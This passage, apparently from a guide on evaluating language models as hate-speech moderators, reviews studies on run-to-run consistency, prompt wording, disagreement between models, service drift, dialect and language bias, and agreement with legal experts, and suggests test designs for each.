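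### The same prompt again

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, which an operator can reduce by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0, a model outputs the most likely word each time, though answers from commercial services can still vary slightly.

To measure this variation, the tester runs the model on the same sample about ten times, starting a new conversation for every post. One common measure is modal agreement, the share of runs that return a post's most common verdict. A post with eight flags and two clearances has a modal agreement of 80%, but if the model's long-run flag rate for that post is also 80%, two new runs would disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Modal agreement also can't fall below 50% when there are only two possible verdicts, so the tester should also report the share of posts with unanimous runs. A post that gets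 the rarer verdict 10% of the time would still look unanimous in about 35% of ten-run tests.

Recent measurements come mostly from other tasks. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average modal agreement of 81% over ten runs with four Claude models, but on average only about 8 of the 26 prompts got the same verdict in all ten runs. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical prompts days or weeks apart. Two Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, and Luna, at a temperature of 1, did so 85.6% of the time.

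In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran small open models on moderation, set to always pick the most likely answer. The standard deviation of their error rates across three runs with different random seeds was at most 1.2 percentage points. The settings may therefore matter as much as the model.

An operator can reduce the randomness by taking a majority vote among several runs, much as with several models. This makes verdicts more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If the model judges a post wrongly 80% of the time, the majority of five runs will be wrong 94% of the time.

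### The same rule in other words

To check consistency across wordings, the tester writes several versions of the rule and runs the same posts under each. Someone who knows the standard has to confirm that the versions mean the same thing, since replacing "likely" with "possible", for example, would lower the threshold for harm. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found low agreement between verdicts under reworded prompts, but when three people rated how closely pairs of those prompts described the same task, the average was only 76 out of 100. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect differences in meaning.

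The new versions also shouldn't assign the model a personality. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) assigned models 16 personality types and found that the choice of type changed their hate speech verdicts.

As with severity scores, the tester should allow for ordinary variation between runs, in this case by subtracting it from the disagreement between wordings. If a model gives the same answer on 97% of posts when the prompt is repeated and on 91% when it is reworded, the wording accounts for about six points. *JudgeSense* (2026) used this method on 25 models, for tasks other than hate speech, and found that rewording reduced agreement in almost every combination of model and task.

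The most reassuring result for hate speech comes from *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), which tested four large models on 1,000 potentially harmful sentences under ten prompts, with ten runs per prompt. The prompts differed in length, rating scale and definition of hate speech. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.9 within each model, so the prompt made little difference. But the sentences seem to have been blunt statements built from templates. Casanova and colleagues found that changing the definition did shift verdicts on collected posts.

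Hu's results were less stable. He reworded the instruction and, in a separate test, swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". He did this with four small models on three data sets, none of them specifically about hate speech. These are some of the results, with the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged first and the share of harmful texts missed second:

| Model and data set | Original prompt | Reworded | Letters swapped |
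|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 49% / 1% | 33% / 3% |
| Qwen2.5, XSTest | 21% / 0% | 24% / 0% | 16% / 3% |
| Gemma 2, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 30% / 6% | 4% / 46% |
| OLMo 2, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 6% / 50% | 73% / 2% |

XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous and requests that are dangerous, and Ethics contains short descriptions of right and wrong actions. Hu reports that rewording left the main direction of error unchanged in 11 of 12 cases. An unchanged direction is weak evidence of stability, because Llama still counts as over-flagging after its verdicts changed on at least 48% of the harmless XSTest requests. Swapping the answer letters reversed the direction of error in four cases, all with Gemma or OLMo. A tester who asks for a lettered answer should run the sample with the letters both ways round, as with the order of questions in a severity rating.

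*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that formatting the same policy differently can change decisions on particular posts while the overall scores look the same. So testers should report the share of posts whose verdict changes under at least one wording, as well as the average disagreement between pairs of wordings.

A model may pass this check without applying the rule, as Llama 3 seems to have done with quoted hate speech in Dragomir's tests.

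### The same post, different models

Suppose two models judge the same 1,000 posts and each is 90% accurate, so each makes 100 mistakes. They agree on a post when both are right or both are wrong, so how often they agree depends on how many mistakes they share.

| Mistakes in common | Posts on which the models disagree |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 (0%) |
| 50 | 100 (10%) |
| 10, as expected if mistakes are independent | 180 (18%) |
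| 0 | 200 (20%) |

An operator who replaces one model with the other could reverse the verdict on a fifth of all posts without changing the accuracy. Even if the models agree on every post, they both misjudge the same 100.

Hu's main comparison uses about 1,400 texts from seven data sets, half harmful and half harmless. Two of the models had similar accuracy but made different errors. GPT-4.1 mini was 85% accurate, wrongly flagging 6% of harmless texts and missing 25% of harmful ones. Gemma 2 was 83% accurate, wrongly flagging 27% of harmless texts and missing 7.5% of harmful ones. These error rates mean that the two models gave opposite verdicts on at least 19% of the texts.

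Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, showed that even almost identical models can classify the same post differently. They trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed close enough to an existing model. Across four data sets, at least two of the 35 versions had opposite results on 34.2% of posts. On average, two versions differed on 8.3% of posts.

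The first figure grows as more models are added, since one disagreeing model is enough to make a post contested, so a tester who compares two or three models should report the second. Gomez and colleagues liken the contested verdicts to a judge flipping a coin, and argue that they can't meet the Covenant's requirement that law, not chance, determine when speech is restricted. The comparison somewhat overstates the randomness, since by their own estimate the models split about 86 to 14 on the average contested post.

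Conflicts also appeared on posts that human raters had judged unanimously, so ambiguous wording can't explain all of them. These results are now dated. The classifiers were small, and the existing model they were compared with was only 58% to 68% accurate on three of the four data sets. Operators who prompt a large model still choose between models with similar scores, though they don't choose the random seed used in training.

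### One million sentences and seven systems

Fasching and Lelkes made the largest comparison. They built 958,500 hostile sentences by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, an incitement or call to action. For example, a sentence could say that all members of a group are a plague on society and need to be wiped out. About 380,000 more sentences were positive or neutral.

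They tested seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). The general models received a short prompt that asked for a score from 1 to 10 and a yes-or-no flag, without defining hate speech. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. This table shows the averages for two target groups:

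| System | Christians | "Woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Perspective | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Scores varied least for groups defined by sexual orientation (a standard deviation of 0.19), gender (0.22) and race (0.23). They varied most for groups defined by education or by a particular interest, such as animal rights activists (both 0.31). The standard deviation was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. These figures probably overstate the disagreement between systems, because they also seem to include differences between mild and extreme phrases. The paper gives "woke people" as an example of sharp disagreement, but the seven systems' averages for that group have a standard deviation of only about 0.18.

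Different scores also don't always mean different verdicts. A moderation service's score expresses confidence that a text is prohibited, while the general models rated how hateful it was. Each system also has its own cut-off for flagging a text. Fasching and Lelkes infer from the data that OpenAI's service flags a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. The general models' cut-offs also varied by target group. Fasching and Lelkes don't report how often two systems gave opposite verdicts on the same sentence, which an operator would need to know.

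The systems differed most on positive sentences that contain a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". Claude reacted to the slur, while OpenAI's service reacted to the friendly sentence around it. For slurs against Black people, Claude's average scores were between 0.86 and 1.00, and those of OpenAI's service were between 0.02 and 0.14.

Either could be right, depending on the standard. A platform rule that bans slurs outright might support Claude's high scores, but a friendly sentence is not incitement under the Rabat threshold test. The standard also matters for praise of Ku Klux Klan members, which Mistral's service scored above 0.99 and OpenAI's at 0.03. Such praise would break a rule against praising hateful organisations but not one against attacking protected groups.

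The study therefore can't show which system was most accurate. Its hostile sentences include combinations such as "Some rich people are too sensitive", which few standards would ban. Mistral's moderation service gave the most uniform scores, with the middle half within 0.014 of each other, so it barely distinguished insults from calls for extermination. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers are now comparing the systems' results with human judgments.

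A tester choosing between models should give each one the same written definition, which Fasching and Lelkes deliberately left out. The tester should then report the disagreement rate for each target group and have experts label the posts on which the models differ. The experts should also label a sample of the posts on which the models agree, to find mistakes the models share.

### The same service months later

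A provider can change a model or its safety filters without telling anyone. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system to detect such changes. From July to September 2025, they gave text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues to OpenAI's moderation service every week. Every two weeks, they asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and, after its release in August, GPT-5 to repeat the same text, and counted how often each refused. The method would also work for hate speech verdicts, though refusing to repeat an encyclopedia page isn't one.

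GPT-5 refused 1.2% of pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, which fits OpenAI's announcement that the newer model would refuse less. Other changes were unannounced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation service showed no similar rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 repeated 173 of the pages (5.5%) on some occasions and refused them on others, compared with 62 pages for GPT-5 and 7 for DeepSeek in English.

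The percentages for single topics make the changes look larger than they are, because each topic had only about ten pages. The rise to 20% on abortion came from two pages, and the rise on Israel probably came from around four. In about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals, the stated reason was the length of the text, so a change in how the model handles long texts could look like a change of policy. The procedure also changed during the study. From 15 August, Dai and colleagues shortened texts that a model had refused as too long and tried again.

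Dai and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the rise in refusals on abortion by running four pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model always refused "History of abortion" and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused the latter in the regular checks. If a model refuses a page 75% of the time, two single checks will differ 37.5% of the time even when the model hasn't changed. The researchers conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase, but they had no set of 100 runs from before September to compare with.

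A tester can avoid this problem by running each post several times on the first day, keeping the results as a baseline, and repeating the runs every month and whenever the provider announces a new version. The tester then reports the share of posts whose majority verdict has changed since the baseline, next to the share that changes between two sets of runs on the same day. If 3% of 500 posts change within a day and 9% after three months, about 30 changes go beyond ordinary variation. The direction of the changes also matters, because 20 new flags and 20 new clearances would leave the overall flagging rate the same.

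After a deliberate change of policy, the tester needs new reference labels and a new baseline. The old results also become useless if the service closes. Chance and Chang report that Perspective, for example, is being deprecated.

Each test post should come with dated background, because the right verdict can change with events, as with the Newcastle post. A model that had information about the riots but still cleared such posts, as it had in a calm month, would be giving consistent but incorrect verdicts.

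## Testing dialects and languages other than English

A model that passes all the earlier checks in English can still be unreliable for people who write in another language or dialect. It may know the language less well, or it may treat a dialect's ordinary words as signs of abuse. The model may also be right where the reference labels are wrong, because people from outside the speech community misread the posts they labelled.

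To tell these apart, a tester needs labels from people who speak the language or dialect, and a mainstream English version of each post. Someone fluent in both should write the English version, and the speakers should confirm that it means the same and deserves the same verdict.

| Likely problem | Verdicts on the original posts | Verdicts on the English versions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the language poorly | Errors in both directions, close to guessing | Mostly right | Speakers and outsiders may agree |
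| The model takes dialect words for abuse | Many wrong flags, few missed violations | Mostly right | Speakers clear posts that the model flags |
| Outsiders mislabelled the posts | Match the speakers' labels better than the outsiders' | Mostly unchanged | Speakers and outsiders disagree |

These problems can occur together, since a model trained on outsiders' labels may learn to misread the dialect as the outsiders do. Testers can also ask the model to translate the post. If the translation is right but the verdict is wrong, the cause probably isn't poor knowledge of the language.

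### African American English

The best-known early study, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), examined two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. A program estimated from each tweet's words whether it was in African American English or in English more typical of white Americans. Workers were more likely to label tweets in African American English "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

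Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly labeled as offensive 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The other classifier wrongly labeled tweets as "abusive" at rates of 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

Measuring only accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Labellers had called most of that collection offensive, so a classifier that tended to predict "offensive" usually matched them.

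To test the labels themselves, Sap and colleagues had new crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and some received instructions to consider the author's likely race. These are the results for tweets in African American English:

| What the worker knew | "Could offend someone" | "Offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
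| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the fall from 26.9% to 23.2%, so the labels depended partly on what the labellers knew about the speaker. But the experiment can't establish which labels were right. That would require labels from speakers of the dialect. Three-quarters of the labellers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

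### Whether newer models repeat the error

Recent studies have found similar biases, mostly in related tasks. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that the toxicity classifier toxic-bert scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. But toxic-bert is an older kind of classifier that doesn't take a written policy as input.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used paired texts in African American and mainstream English to test reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on the African American English texts, and often scored the mainstream version higher. A language model trained with such scores could learn to favor mainstream English. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, a 2025 study of emotion detection, the best-performing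 models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in African American English.

Chance and Chang came closer to testing moderation with their audit of reclaimed slurs, in which the systems did worst on the slur that targets Black people. But every post in that audit contained a slur, so the audit can't show how a model treats the dialect's ordinary words. None of these studies measures how many harmless posts in African American English a current model would remove under a written hate speech rule.

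A tester can measure the effect of dialect by giving the model a few hundred permitted posts, each written in both African American English and mainstream English. If the model flags only the African American English version in 12% of pairs and only the mainstream version in 2%, the dialect adds about 10 percentage points of wrong flags. The tester could then repeat the test and tell the model which dialect each post is in, as Sap and colleagues told their workers. The repeat should also include real violations, to check whether the extra information just makes the model more lenient.

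Errors can also arise before the model sees the post. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) cites evidence that widely used language classifiers were more likely to mistake African American English for a language other than English. An operator that chooses a prompt by detected language might then use the wrong prompt.

### Prompting in eight languages

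In *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) compared prompted language models with classifiers trained to detect hate speech. They prompted four small open models, including Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), with up to five hateful and five harmless examples. The classifiers, XLM-T and mDeBERTa, were trained on labelled posts in each language.

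The table gives the best macro-F1 for each approach, on a scale from 0 to 100. The collected posts are mostly tweets, and the functional tests come from *Multilingual HateCheck*, which doesn't cover Turkish.

| Language | Collected posts, trained | Collected posts, prompted | Functional tests, trained | Functional tests, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82.8 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 87.4 |
| Portuguese | 73.2 | 73.7 | 58.9 | 86.6 |
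| Hindi | 59.2 | 54.9 | 24.9 | 66.0 |
| Arabic | 70.3 | 70.6 | 25.5 | 71.9 |
| French | 51.6 | 55.6 | 26.6 | 84.6 |
| Italian | 79.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 | 84.2 |
| German | 80.4 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 89.7 |
| Turkish | 92.7 | 81.8 | – | – |

The trained classifiers did better on collected posts in five of the eight languages, but the prompted models did better on the functional tests in all seven languages that had them. This can happen because a trained classifier learns which groups the users in one collection attack, which words they use and what the labellers counted as hate speech. That knowledge helps with test posts from the same collection, but most of it doesn't help with the functional sentences, which come from elsewhere.

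The share of hateful texts also differs, from 11% of the French tweets and 12% of the Hindi ones to about 70% of the functional sentences. A program that labelled every functional sentence as not hateful would score about 23, so the trained classifiers' scores of 25 to 27 in Hindi, Arabic and French suggest that they labelled nearly everything that way. The prompted models' large leads in those languages therefore partly reflect how badly the classifiers transferred. The lead was smallest in German, where the training posts included many that people had written to fool classifiers, which resemble functional tests.

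High scores on functional tests therefore don't mean that a prompted model is ready for real posts. On the French and Hindi tweets, a program that never flagged anything would score about 47, not far below the score of either approach.

The best prompt differed by language. One prompt asked whether the post entailed the statement that it contained hate speech "as defined by social and legal standards". Among the prompts without examples, this one worked best with Qwen on the Arabic tweets, scoring 70.6, but it scored 18.5 on the Spanish tweets and 8.5 on the Portuguese ones. Always giving the same answer would score at least 24 in Portuguese, so 8.5 probably reflects unreadable or reversed answers rather than a poor grasp of Portuguese. A tester should count invalid answers separately for each language.

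Some of Ghorbanpour and colleagues' prompts asked for a translation or step-by-step reasoning, but they limited replies to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to write out either. The study therefore can't show whether translation or reasoning helps. They also seem to have used the test posts to pick the best of many prompts, which favours prompting. An operator should choose the prompt using one set of posts in each language and test it on another set.

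With enough labelled posts, training a model can work better than prompting one. XLM-T matched prompting after training on 100 to 200 labelled posts in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. In Portuguese, Arabic, French and Italian, prompting still did at least as well when XLM-T was trained on 2,000. XLM-T would probably need more labelled posts to match larger, more recent language models.

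### Three Ethiopian languages and mixed English

Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, tested languages for which models have much less training data. They collected comments from Ethiopian TikTok and YouTube accounts in Afaan Oromo, Amharic, Tigrigna, English, and English mixed with one of the other three. Each test set had 500 hateful and 500 other comments. The models received instructions in English and six labelled examples in the comment's language.

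This table gives precision, then recall, for three of the ten models:

| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen (14 billion) | Mistral (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89% / 86% | 88% / 94% | 61% / 100% |
| Mixed English | 66% / 15% | 63% / 40% | 54% / 93% |
| Amharic | 51% / 21% | 49% / 56% | 51% / 100% |
| Tigrigna | 46% / 32% | 46% / 54% | 50% / 96% |
| Afaan Oromo | 56% / 9% | 42% / 24% | 50% / 90% |

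Flagging comments at random would give a precision of 50%, because half the comments were hateful. In the three Ethiopian languages, these models' precision was little better than that, and sometimes worse. GPT-4o flagged few comments and missed most of the hateful ones, while Mistral flagged nearly everything.

Mistral's F1 score of 67.3% in Amharic was the highest for any Ethiopian language. But Mistral flagged about 986 of the 1,000 comments, and flagging all of them would have scored 66.7%. Anyone choosing a model by F1 alone would therefore have picked one that barely distinguished hateful comments from harmless ones.

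The contrast with English suggests that the models know these languages poorly, but that can't explain every result. A smaller Qwen model (7 billion parameters) was 36.5% accurate in Tigrigna, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It must have been reacting to something more common in the harmless comments, or the labels must contain a systematic error. Translated pairs could help determine which.

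Native speakers labelled the comments, but the evidence on how well they agreed is limited. Ibrahim and colleagues reused figures from an earlier project, in which kappa between pairs of labellers on Amharic posts was 0.32 to 0.46. The measure was strict, because two people agreed only if they chose the same target, type and style of abuse. The comparison included the people who labelled Tigrigna and Afaan Oromo, but it used only Amharic posts, so nobody measured agreement in those two languages.

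GPT-4o's recall fell from 86% in English to 15% in mixed English. The two sets contain different comments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing languages. A tester could isolate it by having bilingual speakers rewrite the English comments, mixing languages as people in Ethiopia do.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. The published results also contain errors. Two models have identical figures in several places, and GPT-4o's printed recall in Afaan Oromo (8.0%) doesn't fit its accuracy and F1 score, which imply 8.8%.

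### Recent results on Multilingual HateCheck

*Multilingual HateCheck* extends HateCheck's functional tests to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with 36,582 sentences in total. Native speakers adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally, and chose target groups that matter locally, such as lower-caste people in Hindi. Because the sentences differ, scores in two languages are not strictly comparable.

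Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five open systems on these tests and the English ones. Three were guard models, which are language models trained to check what people send to chatbots. They measured how often each system flagged harmless sentences that resemble hate and how often it missed implicit hate, which contains no slurs or swearing. These are some results for the two larger guard models:

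| Language | Qwen3Guard (8 billion), harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard, hate missed | PolyGuard (7 billion), harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| French | 30% | 12% | 63% | 5% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi, in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both models have their lowest rate of wrong flags in Hindi, but they also miss more hate in Hindi than in any other language. The low rate of wrong flags therefore probably reflects a poorer grasp of Hindi rather than fairer treatment of Hindi speakers.

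Sabadin and colleagues also calculated AUC, which measures how well a model distinguishes hateful from harmless sentences regardless of the chosen cut-off. Random guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over nine languages, AUC rose from 0.65 for a small Qwen3Guard model to 0.81 for each of the two larger ones. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers labelled the sentences with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so the sentences themselves don't explain the models' low scores.

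Each language may need its own cut-off. Another system, an open toxicity classifier, gave harmless sentences a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a cut-off of 0.5 would flag the typical harmless sentence in Portuguese but not in French.

French also illustrates the problem of unreliable labels. The three guard models matched or beat the native speakers in French, but only because the speakers had called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. *Multilingual HateCheck* attributes most such disagreement to labellers not following the guidelines, but Sabadin and colleagues consider some of the French cases contested. Scores on those cases are hard to interpret until someone settles how they should be labelled.

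The test used the guard models outside their intended task and did not give them HateCheck's definition of hate speech, so some wrong flags may reflect a broader safety policy. All three authors have roles at a moderation company that favours detecting behaviour over vocabulary, although they tested none of its products and released the results for each sentence.

### Local slang and coded terms

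*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) built similar tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and found that models had the most trouble with slang. Language models drafted most of the translations and native speakers edited them. Three more native speakers per language then checked 16,415 sentences, of which 13,579 passed and about 5% made no sense because of translation errors or cultural mismatches. A test that relies on machine translation alone would contain more such sentences.

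The standard itself can also differ between countries, so a translated sentence may need a different label. Local experts, guided by legislation, included people living with HIV among the protected groups for the Philippines and Vietnam, but not for Indonesia or Thailand.

Coded terms are harder still, because even a fluent speaker who doesn't know the conflict may miss them. In 2007, for example, some Kenyans called Kikuyu people "madoadoa", which means "spots". A literal English translation turns a call to expel them into a remark about cleaning, so translating a post before the model judges it can remove the evidence the model needs.

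A tester can check whether the model understands such a term by writing several posts and running each with and without a short note on the term's local use:

| Post | Expected label under a rule against calls to expel a group |
|---|---|
| "Remove the madoadoa from our district before the vote" | Violation |
| A laundry tip for removing madoadoa from a shirt | Permitted |
| A warning that politicians are calling Kikuyu people madoadoa | Permitted |

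If the model catches the violation only with the note, it missed it before because it lacked local information. If the note also makes it flag the laundry tip, it is flagging the word regardless of how it is used. Word lists have the same weakness. When Sabadin and colleagues enlarged the English word list in their simplest system, the share of implicit hate it missed fell from 61% to 46%, but wrong flags rose from 53% to 70%.

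People from the affected area should write the notes and date them, since a word can be harmless one year and a call for violence the next. The tester also needs posts with terms that aren't in the notes, because people who want to avoid removal will invent new ones. Without these posts, the test measures only how well the model uses a glossary.

### What to report for each language

A tester should report precision and recall separately for each language and dialect, along with the number of violating and permitted posts tested. If a model catches 9 of 10 violations, its true recall could plausibly be from about 60% to 98%. If it catches 180 of 200, the range is about 85% to 93%.

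Small samples can also make a model look less accurate in some languages purely by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with the same true error rate of 10%. With 100 cases in each, the best and worst languages differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. They estimate that a tester needs about 200 cases per language to detect one with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest, and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points. To measure both missed violations and wrong flags, the tester needs that many violating posts and that many permitted posts in each language. Sentences made from the same template provide less information than the same number of independent cases, since a model often gets all of them right or all of them wrong.

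The report should also state who labelled the posts, which community or region the labellers came from, what they knew about the standard, and how often they agreed in that language. "Native speakers checked the labels" is too vague, since in the Persian severity benchmark they checked only a twelfth of the posts. For a legal standard, the labellers need to know both the dialect and the law. If nobody knows both, a speaker of the dialect can explain what the post means and a lawyer can then apply the rule.

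Precision depends on the base rate, so it can also mislead when the test sets contain different shares of violating posts. If the Spanish set is balanced and the Amharic set reflects an ordinary feed, where few posts violate the standard, the model will have lower precision in Amharic even if it judges both languages equally well. Reporting the share of permitted posts that the model wrongly flags avoids this problem.

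## Comparing verdicts with courts, legal experts and the Oversight Board

A court hears both sides, examines evidence about the speaker and the audience, and gives reasons that a higher court can reject, while even labellers who know both the language and the law usually see only the post. Korre's experts spent about seven hours judging 100 tweets under three countries' laws, which is less than a minute and a half per verdict.

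Most tests against a legal standard measure agreement with labels that lawyers, law students or trained laypeople produced for research, so a model can agree with lawyers' labels and still disagree with courts. The advantage of these labels over rulings is that they can cover ordinary posts that nobody would take to court.

### Eleven definitions and ten law students

*Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this kind, used eleven definitions of hate speech from Canada's Criminal Code, the human rights codes of four Canadian provinces and territories, and the policies of five social media platforms. Ten law students labelled posts from existing data sets as violating, not violating or unclear. At least three students judged each post, and the majority decided its label.

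In the samples from three of the data sets, the original labellers had marked 25 posts as hateful, but the students found only two violations. In one post, the writer asked how anyone could lend money to a person "who can be deported at will". The students considered this discriminatory but not hate speech, which in their reading of the law requires directly insulting, dehumanising or humiliating people.

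Violations were so rare that Luo and colleagues had the students rewrite harmless posts to break the rules. The final set had 165 violations among 2,204 posts. GPT-4 was 92.5% accurate on it, but a program that always answered "does not violate" would have been about 91% accurate. GPT-4's macro-F1 was only 41 out of 100.

The explanations were often worse than the verdicts. One post called women objects and told somebody to "buy another one". GPT-4 correctly found a violation, but it cited the offence of advocating genocide as well as that of promoting hatred. It explained that the post devalued women, which is far from advocating genocide. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-4 often made this kind of mistake. These results are for 2023 models and are weak evidence of how well current ones reason.

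### Constitution, statute and case law in the prompt

*Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025) tested which kind of legal material most helps a model decide whether a German post is incitement to hatred under section 130(1) of the Criminal Code. It used the 150 invented posts from the German data set. Three legal experts had labelled each post, so the reference labels are lawyers' opinions rather than court rulings.

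The prompts drew on three levels of German law:

- **Constitution.** The model had to say whether Article 5(1) of the Basic Law, which guarantees free expression, covered the post. The prompt either only named the article or also quoted it.
- **Statute.** The model had to apply section 130(1). The prompt named the section, quoted it or paraphrased it in simpler language. Two further versions told the model to consider the target group and the conduct before answering, or asked about them in separate steps.
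- **Case law.** The researchers added courts' definitions of the statute's terms to the separate steps, or examples based on decided cases, or both. Each step had three positive and three negative examples.

The researchers tested four open models from 2024. They wrote six versions of each prompt and averaged the results. The table shows the models' average kappa with the experts.

| Legal material | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 | Phi-3 | Qwen2 |
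|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution, article named | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Constitution, article quoted | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Statute, section named | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Statute, section quoted | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Statute, simplified | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Statute, target and conduct considered first | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Statute, separate steps | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
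| Steps with definitions | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Steps with examples | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Steps with definitions and examples | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Experts reached a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.48 for laypeople who answered step-by-step questions and 0.31 for laypeople who had only the statute. The best model reached 0.41, which is between the two groups of laypeople and far below the experts.

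More legal detail in the prompt did not reliably help. Three of the four models did best when the prompt only named an article or section. Courts' definitions did improve the models' answers on the separate steps, raising the average kappa from 0.10 to 0.24. The models did badly when given examples without definitions, partly because they often refused to answer when the prompt contained more hate speech.

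The separate steps also show where the models failed. With definitions in the prompt, Qwen2 had a kappa of 0.68 on whether a post called for violence. Neither Qwen2 nor Command R+ got above 0.05 with any prompt on whether a post incited hatred. Zufall's earlier work found that laypeople have the same difficulty. German courts require incitement to hatred to go beyond "mere rejection and contempt", and a reader has to judge whether a post does.

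### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some of the agreement in that table did not depend on section 130. Ludwig and colleagues repeated the test with other section numbers from the Criminal Code, including section 123, which covers trespass, and section 1000, which does not exist. Posting hate speech is not trespass, so a model that applied section 123 would have cleared every post, and its kappa with the experts would have been about 0.

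| Section named in the prompt | Command R+ | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 (incitement to hatred) | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 123 (trespass) | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 1000 (does not exist) | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Both models' verdicts on incitement matched the experts' more closely when the prompt was about the wrong law. The models were evidently classifying posts by whether they were hateful, regardless of the section number.

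Quoting the law changed this for Command R+. Its kappa was 0.32 with the text of section 130, the same as with the section number alone, but fell to between 0.03 and 0.07 with the text of four irrelevant sections. The two scores of 0.32 therefore mean different things, which only the test with irrelevant sections shows. Qwen2's kappa was still between 0.16 and 0.34 with the irrelevant texts.

Ludwig and colleagues also compared each model's answers about free expression with its answers about section 130. They counted a contradiction when a model called a post both protected and punishable, or neither. When the prompt gave only the laws' names, Command R+ contradicted itself on 60% of posts and Qwen2 on 27%. Some of these may not be real contradictions, since a post that defames one person can be unlawful without inciting hatred against a group, but a rate of 60% is hard to explain that way.

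A tester can run the same controls on any model. Asking about an irrelevant law needs no new labels, because the right answer is always no. The tester can also ask for a finding on each factor and score each finding separately. This catches mistakes like GPT-4's genocide charge, which would count as a success if the tester scored only the verdict.

### Insult and defamation in 2026

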